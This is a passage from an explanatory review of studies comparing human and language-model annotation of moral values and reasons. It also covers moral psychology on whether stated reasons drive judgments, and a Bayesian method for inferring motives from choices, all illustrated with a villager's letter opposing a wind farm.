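All of these scores use human labels as the standard. Skorski and Landowska questioned that standard, using more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to tweets, Reddit comments and news excerpts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral foundations present in the texts, while people missed 52.7%. The models reported a foundation in 16.1% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 10.1% for people.

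If 10 letters in 100 appeal to sanctity, an average model with these error rates would find 8 of them and wrongly flag about 14 others. An average person would find 5 and wrongly flag 9. In both cases, most of the flagged letters would not appeal to sanctity.

But to say that people missed something, someone has to know it was there. Skorski and Landowska did not take a majority vote. They used a Bayesian method that estimates the true label of each text and the error rates of each annotator together. Suppose 20% of letters express fairness, and three annotators each notice it half the time and wrongly report it in 10% of other letters. One says that a particular letter expresses fairness and two say it doesn't. The method compares two products:

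- Fairness is present: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025
- Fairness is absent: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.065

The probability that fairness is present is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.065), or about 28%. One yes counts for more than one no because these annotators miss fairness when it is present more often than they report it when it is absent.

If a language model with a 20% miss rate and a 16% false alarm rate then says yes, the probability rises to about 66%, and the two people who said no would probably be counted as having missed something. The study did something similar by adding each model to the calculation as one more annotator, so each model helped set the standard used to judge it. The tweets and Reddit comments had between three and four human labels each on average, so a model supplied about a fifth of the labels. The news excerpts averaged 1.3 human labels, so a model supplied more than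 40%.

That can't be the whole explanation, since people's estimated miss rates were above 40% for every foundation in all three collections. The method also assumes that each text has one true answer, so it treats any disagreement between two people as a mistake by one of them.

Skorski and Landowska also asked an outside expert to review some posts in which a model had found much more than the annotators had. The expert usually sided with the model, but the researchers had picked posts where people might have missed something, so the review could not measure how often that happens overall. One post condemned a therapist's breach of confidence as immoral, yet no annotator had marked any foundation, which looks like a miss. But Claude marked all five, including sanctity, on the grounds that the post treated confidentiality as sacred.

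A month earlier, the same two researchers had published nearly the opposite result in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025). That paper counted a foundation as present if any one annotator had marked it. By that rule, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 65% of the tweets that expressed sanctity, compared with 8% in the Bayesian study, which used almost the same tweets. The prompts may have differed as well, but the rule alone would make a large difference. If only one of four annotators sees sanctity in a tweet, the rule counts it as present, so a model that agrees with the other three is marked wrong.

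### A value, a demand and a link

Better evidence that people overlook moral content comes from *The Moralization Corpus*, a project in which people checked other people's work. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 short German passages containing words that often signal morality. They were looking for *moralizations*, which combine a moral value, a demand, and an argument linking the two. Only about a fifth of the passages qualified. For example, a report that researchers had gathered data on child poverty did not qualify because it contained no demand.

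Nearly half of the demands were implicit. One passage said that women still earn less than men although the German constitution guarantees equality, and annotators wrote out the demand as "Women should be paid equally." The villager instead states her demand and leaves readers to work out the value. This scheme comes much closer to a premise than a bare label does, because it records what the writer wants and what value supports it, but it leaves out the rule connecting them. A reader given "Equality supports equal pay" cannot tell whether the writer wants equal pay for the same job or equal average earnings.

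The five language models that Becker and colleagues tested had F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.63 for spotting moralizations when given minimal instructions. Detailed instructions raised the best score to 0.78, but adding examples did not reliably help. The models were good at stating the demand in passages that were moralizations, and two raters gave their statements an average of 4.27 out of 5.

Deciding whether a passage was a moralization was harder. In a sample of 150 passages, two student assistants labelled 23–24% as moralizations, three experts labelled 38% on average, and the models labelled 59%. The models often mislabelled neutral descriptions that contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility". Other passages were too short to judge or could reasonably be labelled either way. When the models missed a moralization, it was usually because they failed to detect the demand, and 43 of the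 51 demands they missed were implicit.

The project's final labels count 73 of those 150 passages (49%) as moralizations. The models' 59% is about as far above that figure as the experts' 38% is below it, so the models seem to over-detect moralizations and the experts to under-detect them. The final labels are higher than the experts' figure partly because three experts had rechecked the test-set passages that earlier annotators had called neutral, and found 278 more moralizations among 1,584 passages. No language model's label counted towards that decision. People seem to miss many moralizations on a first reading, although some of the experts' additions may reflect a broader idea of what counts.

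### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can also agree with people about what is wrong and disagree about why. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this with 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions, taking 100 from each of five areas: commonsense morality, duties and excuses (which ETHICS calls deontology), justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and so did seven language models.

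Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88–89% of the time. The humans agreed with each other on 88% of verdicts, so by this measure the models look about as good as another person.

The researchers also asked for moral grounds, meaning the principles behind each verdict. In the commonsense cases, anyone who judged an action wrong picked one or more of ten principles:

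- avoiding harm
- truthfulness
- keeping promises
- justice
- making amends
- doing good
- gratitude
- self-improvement
- freedom
- respect

Machidon and colleagues compared two people's choices using *Jaccard overlap*, the number of principles both picked divided by the number that at least one of them picked. If you choose harm and respect and someone else chooses harm and promises, you share one principle out of three, so your overlap is 0.33. Scores range from 0 for no shared principles to 1 for identical choices.

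| Who is compared | Commonsense cases | Excuse cases |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| The three leading models with each other | 0.687 | 0.478 |
| People with models | 0.350 | 0.235 |

The last row includes four smaller open models and the three leading ones, so it may understate how well the leading models match people. Even so, models overlapped with people only a little less than people overlapped with each other. The larger difference is that the leading models are more alike than people are. Asking several of them why something is wrong will tend to produce a narrower range of principles than asking several people, and three models giving the same reason do not count as three independent opinions.

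The overlap score also depends on how many principles each side picks. If a person chooses only harm and a model chooses harm and respect, the overlap is 0.5, although they agree on the main point. People and models alike chose harm most often in the commonsense cases. After harm, the leading models chose respect more often than people did (26% of their choices, against 18%), while people more often chose promises and truthfulness.

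The difference was clearer in the cases about excuses. In one, someone asks whether you are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. The models judged the theft itself, when the question was whether the theft had any bearing on the toll. Across these cases, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people named a principle, they most often chose promise-keeping (27%), which the models chose much less often.

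This could easily matter to the villager. If the council had promised a vote, "nobody here was asked" would be a complaint about a broken promise. A model biased towards finding disrespect might agree that the council had acted wrongly but suggest an apology, even though she wants the vote.

The study is small, and its five annotators share a broadly Central European background. The researchers chose cases that seemed to depend on moral considerations. They compared only the grounds that people and models gave, which may not be what led them to their verdicts. Newer models may choose differently. But a few examples like the toll booth are enough to show the central result, that agreement on a verdict does not guarantee agreement on the grounds for it.

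### One correct label, or several?

Almost every score in this area relies on each text having a correct label. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whose Values?* that texts often don't have one. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate 5,211 posts from X for how strongly each expressed the 19 values in the later Schwartz scheme. One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw a reminder to be humble about what we assume of others, while the rest saw little or no humility in it.

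For each post, the researchers ranked the 19 values by one person's ratings and measured how closely that ranking correlated with another. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
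| GPT-4o trained on posts where people mostly agreed | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The adjustment used the person's answers to 25 extra questions, chosen because people tended to disagree about them. With this adjustment, the system was better than another person's ratings at predicting what the person would see in a post.

These correlations make people look more divided than they are. If two people each see a faint trace of one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is still slightly below zero. If both see no values, the post is left out of the calculation, although they agree completely. The order of the rows is more informative than the numbers.

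How much annotators agree also depends on the question they are asked. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 when they only had to say whether a given Schwartz value was present. Kappa was 0.58 when Chetvergov and colleagues had people choose one main value out of ten.

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators mainly as error. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) found that removing the noisiest labels from the training data improved classifiers. We would expect this if those labels came from tired or careless annotators. It might also happen if they came from thoughtful people with unusual views, because one view is easier for a classifier to learn than several.

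One way to tell these apart is to check whether an annotator's disagreements follow a pattern. Careless slips should be hard to predict even if you know who is labelling. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) trained BERT on the labels that 23 annotators had given to about 35,000 tweets. When the system also learned each annotator's habits, its average F1 for predicting individual labels rose from 0.63 to 0.73, which suggests that much of the disagreement was systematic. But some of that pattern may not reflect moral differences. A simpler version that learned only how readily each annotator used each label reached 0.67, and someone who labels any tweet with a flag in it "loyalty" is predictable without having a distinctive moral outlook.

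Epstein and colleagues found that for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. A reader who cares a lot about security may be more likely to find it in the villager's letter.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. The models also disagreed more with each other on those texts. This suggests that the disagreement comes more from ambiguous texts or labelling instructions than from a weakness specific to models. Falk and Lapesa write in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* that language-processing researchers now generally accept disagreement as part of any subjective labelling task.

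More than one answer seems right if the question is which values a text expresses to its readers. Two neighbours can read the villager's letter carefully, one seeing fairness and the other security, without either being mistaken. Which values she relied on when she wrote it is a different question, which may have only one correct answer.

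## Whether people's stated reasons are the reasons that move them

Every method described so far starts from what a person says or writes, which could be a mistake. Suppose the villager turned against the wind farm the moment she pictured turbines above her village, and thought of the missing consultation only when a neighbour asked her what was wrong with them. An AI that carefully reconstructed her argument about consultation would then have modelled something that played no part in her decision.

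The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. People usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition, not by reasoning.
2. When they do reason, they mostly look for support for a judgment they have already reached.
3. They cannot tell from the inside that they are doing this, so they sincerely report the reasons they found as the reasons that moved them.
4. A person's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of what produced her judgment.
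5. To understand a person's moral view, an AI must know what produced it.
6. An AI that models her stated reasoning is therefore modelling the wrong thing.

Psychologists have tested the first three claims. The fifth often goes unstated, and no experiment could settle it, because it depends on what the AI is for.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) makes the best-known case for the first claim. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning is slower, and the person is aware of at least some of its steps. In his *social intuitionist model*, intuition usually comes first. If someone then asks for a justification, the person acts like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge seeking the truth.

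The villager's case illustrates the model's six links. She reads the planning notice and at once feels that the project is wrong. When a neighbour asks why, she searches for arguments. She tells him that nobody was asked, which may set off the same feeling in him, or he may come to share her view simply because they are friends. Haidt thinks the other two links are rarer. She might reason her way to a conclusion that goes against her first feeling, or she might imagine being the farmer who needs the rent and have a new feeling that competes with the first.

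Haidt cites a 1966 experiment to show that people misreport their own reasons. Participants took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that the researchers said would cause the same symptoms as a shock. Those who took the pill put up with four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. But only a quarter of them said they had made that connection. The rest gave other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager.

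If people find their reasons after they judge, it is hard to tell whether a belief led to a judgment or followed from it. For example, people who think that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, but Haidt points out that their opposition could equally have produced the belief. He presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and accepts that reasoning sometimes causes moral judgments.

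### Sure that it is wrong, unable to say why

The most famous evidence for the model is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college who decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study, Haidt and two colleagues put this story to 31 students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer argued against the reasons the students gave for condemning it. The share who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Many of the others ended up saying that they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgment while puzzled at having no reasons for it. If people keep a judgment after losing every reason they gave for it, those reasons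 were probably not why they held it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that the students still had their reasons. In the first of three studies with American undergraduates, 24 participants rated how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. They could believe that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would follow for anyone close to them (20).

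The second study repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, about a third could not explain it. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

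In the third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people whose own standards gave them no reason to object. Of 53 students, only 14 accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 had nevertheless condemned the act. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

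These studies are strong evidence against the claim that people condemn Julie and Mark for no reason, but weaker evidence that the reasons came before the judgment. About 36 of the 53 students condemned the act, and all but four held some belief that would support doing so, but a belief can support a person's judgment without having produced it. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong. In the third study, they asked about harm four weeks after asking for the verdict.

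Some evidence also supports Haidt. *Moral Dumbfounding*, an online text on moral psychology, quotes his account of a second experiment, in which half the participants had to do an attention task during the interview. The distraction made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments. We would expect this result if people use mental effort to find reasons rather than to reach a judgment, but also if distracted people have reasons and struggle to put them into words.

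In any case, the interviews are a reason for chatbots to be cautious. Suppose a chatbot tells the villager to assume that a consultation would have changed nothing, and she stops mentioning consultation. She may only be going along with the exercise, so her silence doesn't show that she never cared about being asked.

### Wanting a particular answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) explains how people can search for reasons in a biased way without noticing. Sometimes they want whatever answer is correct, but when they want a particular answer, they search their memories for facts and rules that support it. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures. She feels objective because each memory is real, and she doesn't realise that other things she knows could support the opposite conclusion.

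But Kunda also argues that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often have to accept a conclusion they dislike. So stated reasons can affect what people believe even when a wish prompted the search for them. The villager may have looked for a complaint because she feared for the price of her house. But if she then learned that the council had written to every household, and she could find no other objection, she might have to drop her opposition.

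Wanting to be right can also improve people's thinking, if it comes early enough. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda describes, participants who expected to have to justify their verdicts were less swayed by whichever evidence they saw first. The effect disappeared when participants learned this only after seeing the evidence. Asking the villager for her reasons after she has decided may therefore come too late to affect how she decided.

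It is hard to tell from the outside whether someone's reasoning is motivated. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists this among the field's open questions, along with what triggers motivated reasoning. A villager who writes a letter dismissing the council's assurances may be protecting her house price, or she may have watched the council ignore residents for 20 years. The letter could be equally one-sided in either case, so an AI cannot diagnose a hidden motive from one-sided evidence alone.

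### Defending an answer one never gave

The most striking support for the third claim, that people can't tell which reasons moved them, comes from an experiment that used a magic trick. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated statements on current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

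On the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements covered reversed versions of them. When the person turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the reversed versions. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

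People corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice *choice blindness*. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and unanimously agreed that 53% of participants had clearly defended, at least once, the opposite of a view they had given minutes earlier. The reasons these participants gave for the opposite views cannot be what led them to their original answers.

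People were more likely to notice that an answer had been reversed when they felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Politically active people caught more reversals in statements about current issues than in statements about general principles. A villager who has written to her council about her own village is probably more like an activist responding to a current issue than a passer-by filling in a form.

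The experiment supports the claim that people misreport their reasons, but it also weakens Haidt's claim that intuitions drive their judgments. Hall and colleagues point out that if a gut feeling had produced each answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. The explanations may still have been sincere, since someone can care about both privacy and safety and defend whichever one a form seems to show she chose.

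Reasons people make up afterwards can still affect what they think next. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that used the same kind of trick, the first with 140 people. False feedback about participants' earlier answers, together with the reasoning they came up with to explain it, led to lasting changes in their attitudes. If an AI wrongly tells the villager that she wants a veto and asks her to explain why, she might come to want one.

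### When thinking about reasons changes the verdict

Experiments in which people are told how to think give more direct evidence that reasons matter. The PsyPost news report *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about their reasons before judging a dilemma, and others had to rely on their intuitions. In all three, those who thought about reasons were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. In the third, thinking about one's intuitions did not have the same effect.

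This shows that reasoning can change moral judgments, at least when an experimenter asks people to reason. It doesn't show how often they do so unprompted, and Haidt's model already allows for such cases as exceptions.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a different kind of reply, based on what it is to value something. You can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for yourself, which counts against the view, held by some philosophers, that valuing is a kind of desire. Scheffler thinks that valuing something is partly seeing it as a source of reasons and giving it weight when deciding what to do. Someone who values privacy will consider how a proposal affects privacy whenever that is relevant. If being consulted never carried any weight in the villager's decisions, it would be odd to say that she valued it, however warmly she felt about the idea.

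If Scheffler is right, what people say when they deliberate is evidence of their values. The evidence is imperfect, because a person may leave out part of her deliberation when she explains herself, or cite a value she thinks will impress the council. Scheffler's view also doesn't cover choices made without deliberation, which Haidt thinks are the most common kind.

### Points and explanations in a Dutch consultation

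In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) built Scheffler's view into a set of methods for estimating people's values. They say they are not trying to model moral decisions as Haidt describes them. They assume that if a person chose by deliberating about her values, those values will show up in her explanation.

The study used a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality where earlier energy projects had met public resistance. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or having inhabitants do it themselves. 876 of them explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 written motivations in total. Annotators had labelled the values in each motivation, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness,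 nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

To infer values from points, the researchers had to link each policy to the values it serves. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 motivations supporting that policy. The resulting table was initially the same for everyone, but some of the methods then adjusted it for each person.

Imagine a participant who gives 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and writes that residents should make their own decisions. She gives the other 40 to large-scale generation in a few places and doesn't explain why. In the starting table, all five values are relevant to the first policy, but only cost and landscape are relevant to the second. Going by her points alone, cost and landscape score 60 + 40 = 100 each, and the other three values score 60. Her choices therefore suggest that she cares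 most about cost and landscape, while her words mention only self-determination. The five methods treat this clash differently:

| Method | Treatment of a clash | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Ignores her words | Cost and landscape tied first, the rest tied below |
| Motivations only | Ignores her points and counts how often she mentions each value | Self-determination first, the rest tied below |
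| Tie-breaker | Follows her points, and uses her words only to separate tied values | Cost and landscape, then self-determination, then leadership and cooperation |
| Motivations over choices | Stops counting higher-ranked values she did not mention towards the policy she explained | Leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied on 60, then cost and landscape on 40 |
| Motivations compared across policies | If she gives different values for two policies that both serve both values, counts each value only where she mentioned it | Same as choices only, because she explained just one policy |

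Liscio and colleagues also ran the last two methods in sequence, followed by the tie-breaker. For this participant, the combination ranked self-determination first, then leadership and cooperation, then cost and landscape.

To judge the results, two people who knew the consultation read participants' choices and motivations and decided which of two values mattered more to each participant. The researchers chose pairs of values that their methods had ranked differently. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (kappa 0.247). On those 122, the combined method matched the evaluators' judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Motivations alone did almost as well, and comparing motivations across policies did slightly worse than choices alone.

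The words helped a great deal, but the comparison favoured them. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies in the starting table, so the choices-only method ranked it first, or tied for first, for every participant. The evaluators had also read the motivations and naturally used them. Nobody asked the participants what they valued. The study therefore shows that using people's words makes a program's interpretation more like an informed outsider's, but a rationalisation can mislead an outsider too.

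When a participant's points and words clash, the annotators or a program may have mislabelled her words. The clash may also be real, for example because she thinks a policy serves values that other people don't associate with it. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, but asking everyone would take too long. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed starting with the people whose choices and motivations implied the most different rankings, and checking whether the program had understood what they wrote.

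They tested this by simulation, using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' replies. They trained a Dutch version of BERT to recognise values from a growing set of these labels. Choosing people by the size of the clash did not clearly beat choosing them at random or choosing the motivations with the least certain predictions. All three approaches came close to the program's best performance after it had trained on about 30% of the motivations. Choosing by clash also tended to pick people who had written very little. This left most of their values tied, which counted as a large difference from their choices but gave the program little to learn from. Because nobody questioned real participants, the test does not show whether such a conversation would help them.

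### What would justify a view, and what produced it

The case against modelling stated reasoning depends on the fifth claim, that understanding a moral view means knowing what produced it. That claim is true only for some purposes.

A *rational reconstruction* sets out what would justify a view. The villager's might be that a council must consult residents before approving a large project, that this council did not, and so its approval should not stand. The reconstruction succeeds if the conclusion follows from the premises and she accepts them when she sees them. It can succeed even if she thought of the argument after making up her mind, just as a proof can be sound although the mathematician guessed the theorem first.

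A *causal model* describes what produced the view and what would change it. Her opposition might come mostly from worry about her house, and a consultation might soften it only a little. The best test is to change something and watch what she does. Asking her to predict her own reaction is a weaker test, since the people in the shock experiment could not even explain what they had just done. We can build such a model without experimenting on her by inferring her motives from her choices.

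The council needs only the reconstruction of the residents' argument to judge whether it treated them wrongly. An official summarising letters also needs only the reconstruction, because a council owes people who write to it an answer to the case they made. But a developer forecasting how many residents would drop their objections if they were given a vote needs a causal model of what moves them, and so does a mediator deciding whether to offer a vote or a price guarantee.

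Someone helping the villager think her position through could use both her stated principle and a prediction of how she would react to losing a fair vote. If she would still object, something other than the principle may be driving her. A council that mistakes her principle for a prediction may hold the vote she asked for, win it, and be surprised when she keeps objecting.

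## Inferring motives from choices and words

If a colleague carries an empty mug towards the office kitchen, we guess that she wants coffee and expects to find some there. Pöppel and Kopp (2019) point out in *Satisficing Mentalizing* that we would make the same guess even if we knew the coffee had just run out, because we can attribute to her a belief that we know is false. *Inverse planning* works backwards from someone's observed choices to the goals and beliefs that would make those choices likely. Researchers have also built on it to predict emotions, such as the colleague's disappointment at finding the pot empty.

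### Bayes' rule

Inverse planning usually relies on *Bayes' rule*, which says how much to change our minds when we see new evidence. Suppose we think it equally likely that the colleague wants coffee and that she wants to wash her mug. She then stops at the coffee machine. We think someone who wanted coffee would stop there 90% of the time, and someone who wanted to wash a mug only 10% of the time. For each explanation, we multiply how likely it was beforehand by how likely it makes what she did:

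- She wants coffee: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- She wants to wash her mug: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

These products add up to 0.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives a 90% chance that she wants coffee and a 10% chance that she wants to wash up. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(motive | choice) = P(choice | motive) × P(motive) / P(choice)

P(motive) is the *prior*, our estimate before seeing the choice. P(choice | motive) is the *likelihood*, and the result is the *posterior*. When she makes another choice, the posterior becomes the new prior and we repeat the calculation.

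The arithmetic is easy, but good likelihoods are much harder to find because they require a theory of how people with a given motive behave.

### A formula for what someone wants

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, supply such a theory for a very simple situation. One person chooses between two ways of paying herself and someone else, and the other person has no say. A *utility function* turns each option into a number for how much the chooser values it. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, one of their functions is:

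U = V_self × s^γ + V_other × o^γ − α × max(o − s, 0)^γ − β × max(s − o, 0)^γ

The symbols mean:

- *U* is the option's utility for the chooser.
- *s* is what she gets herself, and *o* is what the other person gets.
- *V_self* is the weight she puts on her own payoff (self-interest).
- *V_other* is the weight she puts on the other person's payoff (altruism). It is negative if she wants the other person to do badly.
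- *α* is how much she dislikes being behind, which the researchers call envy.
- *β* is how much she dislikes being ahead, which they call guilt.
- *max(x, 0)* is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so envy matters only when she is behind and guilt only when she is ahead.
- *γ* is an exponent. If it is below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. If it is above 1, each extra point matters more.

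People don't always choose the option they value most, so the model also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. For options A and B, the chance of choosing A is:

P(A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and *τ* is the *temperature*, which sets how random her choices are. At a low temperature she nearly always takes the option with the higher utility, while at a high temperature she picks each option about half the time.

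### One choice, three motives

Say someone picks "4 for me, 4 for you" over "5 for me, 1 for you". We consider three motives and think them equally likely. In all of them she gives her own payoff a weight of 1. If she is an altruist, she also gives the other person's payoff a weight of 0.5. If she feels guilt at being ahead, she instead subtracts half of the gap. If she is self-interested, she cares about nothing else. With the exponent and temperature set to 1, the formulas give:

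| Motive | Utility of 4 and 4 | Utility of 5 and 1 | Chance of picking 4 and 4 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 | 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Guilt | 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Self-interest | 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the probability of her choice under that motive, divided by the sum of the three probabilities (1.62). Her choice makes self-interest less likely but barely distinguishes guilt from altruism, since both make an equal split likely.

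She then adds, "It would not be fair for me to get more," which we can treat as more evidence. Suppose a person who dislikes being ahead would say this with probability 0.6, and a person with either of the other motives with probability 0.2. Multiplying by the current probabilities gives 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for guilt and 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for the other two motives together, so the probability of guilt rises from 0.45 to about 0.71.

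The result depends on the 0.2, which is the chance that someone would appeal to fairness although something else moved her. If people often rationalise, that chance is higher and the remark tells us less:

| Chance of the remark under the other motives | Probability of guilt after the remark |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |

At 0.6, people with every motive say it equally often, so the remark has no effect. At 0.8, it counts slightly against guilt, because people with other motives say it more often than people who feel guilty. An AI that takes the villager's complaint about consultation at face value is in effect assuming a number near the top of the table. One that dismisses it as a cover for worry about house prices is assuming a number near the bottom, and neither assumption comes from her letter.

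Another choice can help where words are ambiguous. Suppose we had heard no remark and offered her "1 for me, 1 for you" or "1 for me, 5 for you". She gets 1 either way and never more than the other person, so she would be indifferent if she were moved by guilt or self-interest, while an altruist picks the second option 88% of the time. If she picks it, the probability of altruism rises from 0.38 to 0.52, but if she picks the equal split, it falls to 0.13 and the probability of guilt rises to 0.64. For the villager, a comparable question might be whether she would want the next valley consulted about a project that could not affect her.

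### What people turn out to want, and to expect

Stanley and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people infer motives in roughly this way. In the first, 83 participants watched four computer characters make choices and then predicted what each would choose next. One character wanted both players to do well, one cared only about itself, one wanted to win and one chose to lose points.

The researchers scored each model by how unlikely it made the participants' predictions, so lower scores are better. The Bayesian model scored 5,811. A version without learning scored 10,684, one that used only the last choice scored 12,058, and random guessing scored 13,272. The best of more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few types, such as good and evil, scored about 8,470. So participants seemed to place each character on a scale of selfishness and altruism rather than in a category.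 The worked example sorts motives into three categories, so it is cruder than the reasoning it illustrates.

In the second experiment, 73 students played each other in groups of four to eight, sometimes choosing and sometimes predicting. All payoffs were random numbers from 1 to 5, which helps separate altruism from guilt. Many earlier studies had people divide a fixed sum, where giving more to the other person also narrows the gap between them, so the two motives look the same.

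The researchers compared 526 utility functions. The best one has seven parameters, measures each payoff against the alternative option, and allows different exponents for the chooser's payoff, the other person's payoff and the gap between them. But when they also tested a second function, which treats payoffs as gains or losses around the midpoint of 3, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better, so no single function suited everyone even in this simple setting.

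These are the average weights for the students' own choices, next to what they expected of others at the start:

| Motive | Students' own choices | What they expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The students expected strangers to mind being behind but not being ahead, whereas the strangers mostly minded being ahead but not being behind. An AI that learned its priors from what people assume about each other could therefore start with mistaken beliefs about them. The study found no clear sign that students projected their own motives onto others, although a sample of 73 could easily be too small to detect a weak tendency.

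Two of the paper's claims need care. It reports that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure is the average of 30 people's ratios, after leaving out those with negative weights. On average, the same 30 people put 75.5% of their combined weight on themselves, or about three to one, so a few extreme ratios probably account for much of the ninefold figure. The paper also reports that a third of students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, and interprets this as a sign of spite. As Stanley and colleagues acknowledge, some may have been punishing a player they expected to meet again. And since the average weight was close to zero, errors in the estimates would give some indifferent or mildly kind people negative weights.

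To measure those errors, the researchers simulated 73 players who followed the best formula exactly and made 60 choices each, then estimated the formula's weights and exponents from those choices. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for the altruism weight and 0.83 for self-interest, but only 0.60 for guilt and below 0.4 for two of the exponents. An AI reading a letter to the council does not have 60 choices with known payoffs, and the writer is not following a formula.

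A weight on guilt is not a moral assumption either. Stanley and colleagues note that their "guilt" requires no belief about having wronged anyone. A person might dislike being ahead because she thinks unequal shares are unfair, or because she finds it embarrassing. The remark about fairness helps distinguish these motives, if we can trust it.

### Inferring one value from another

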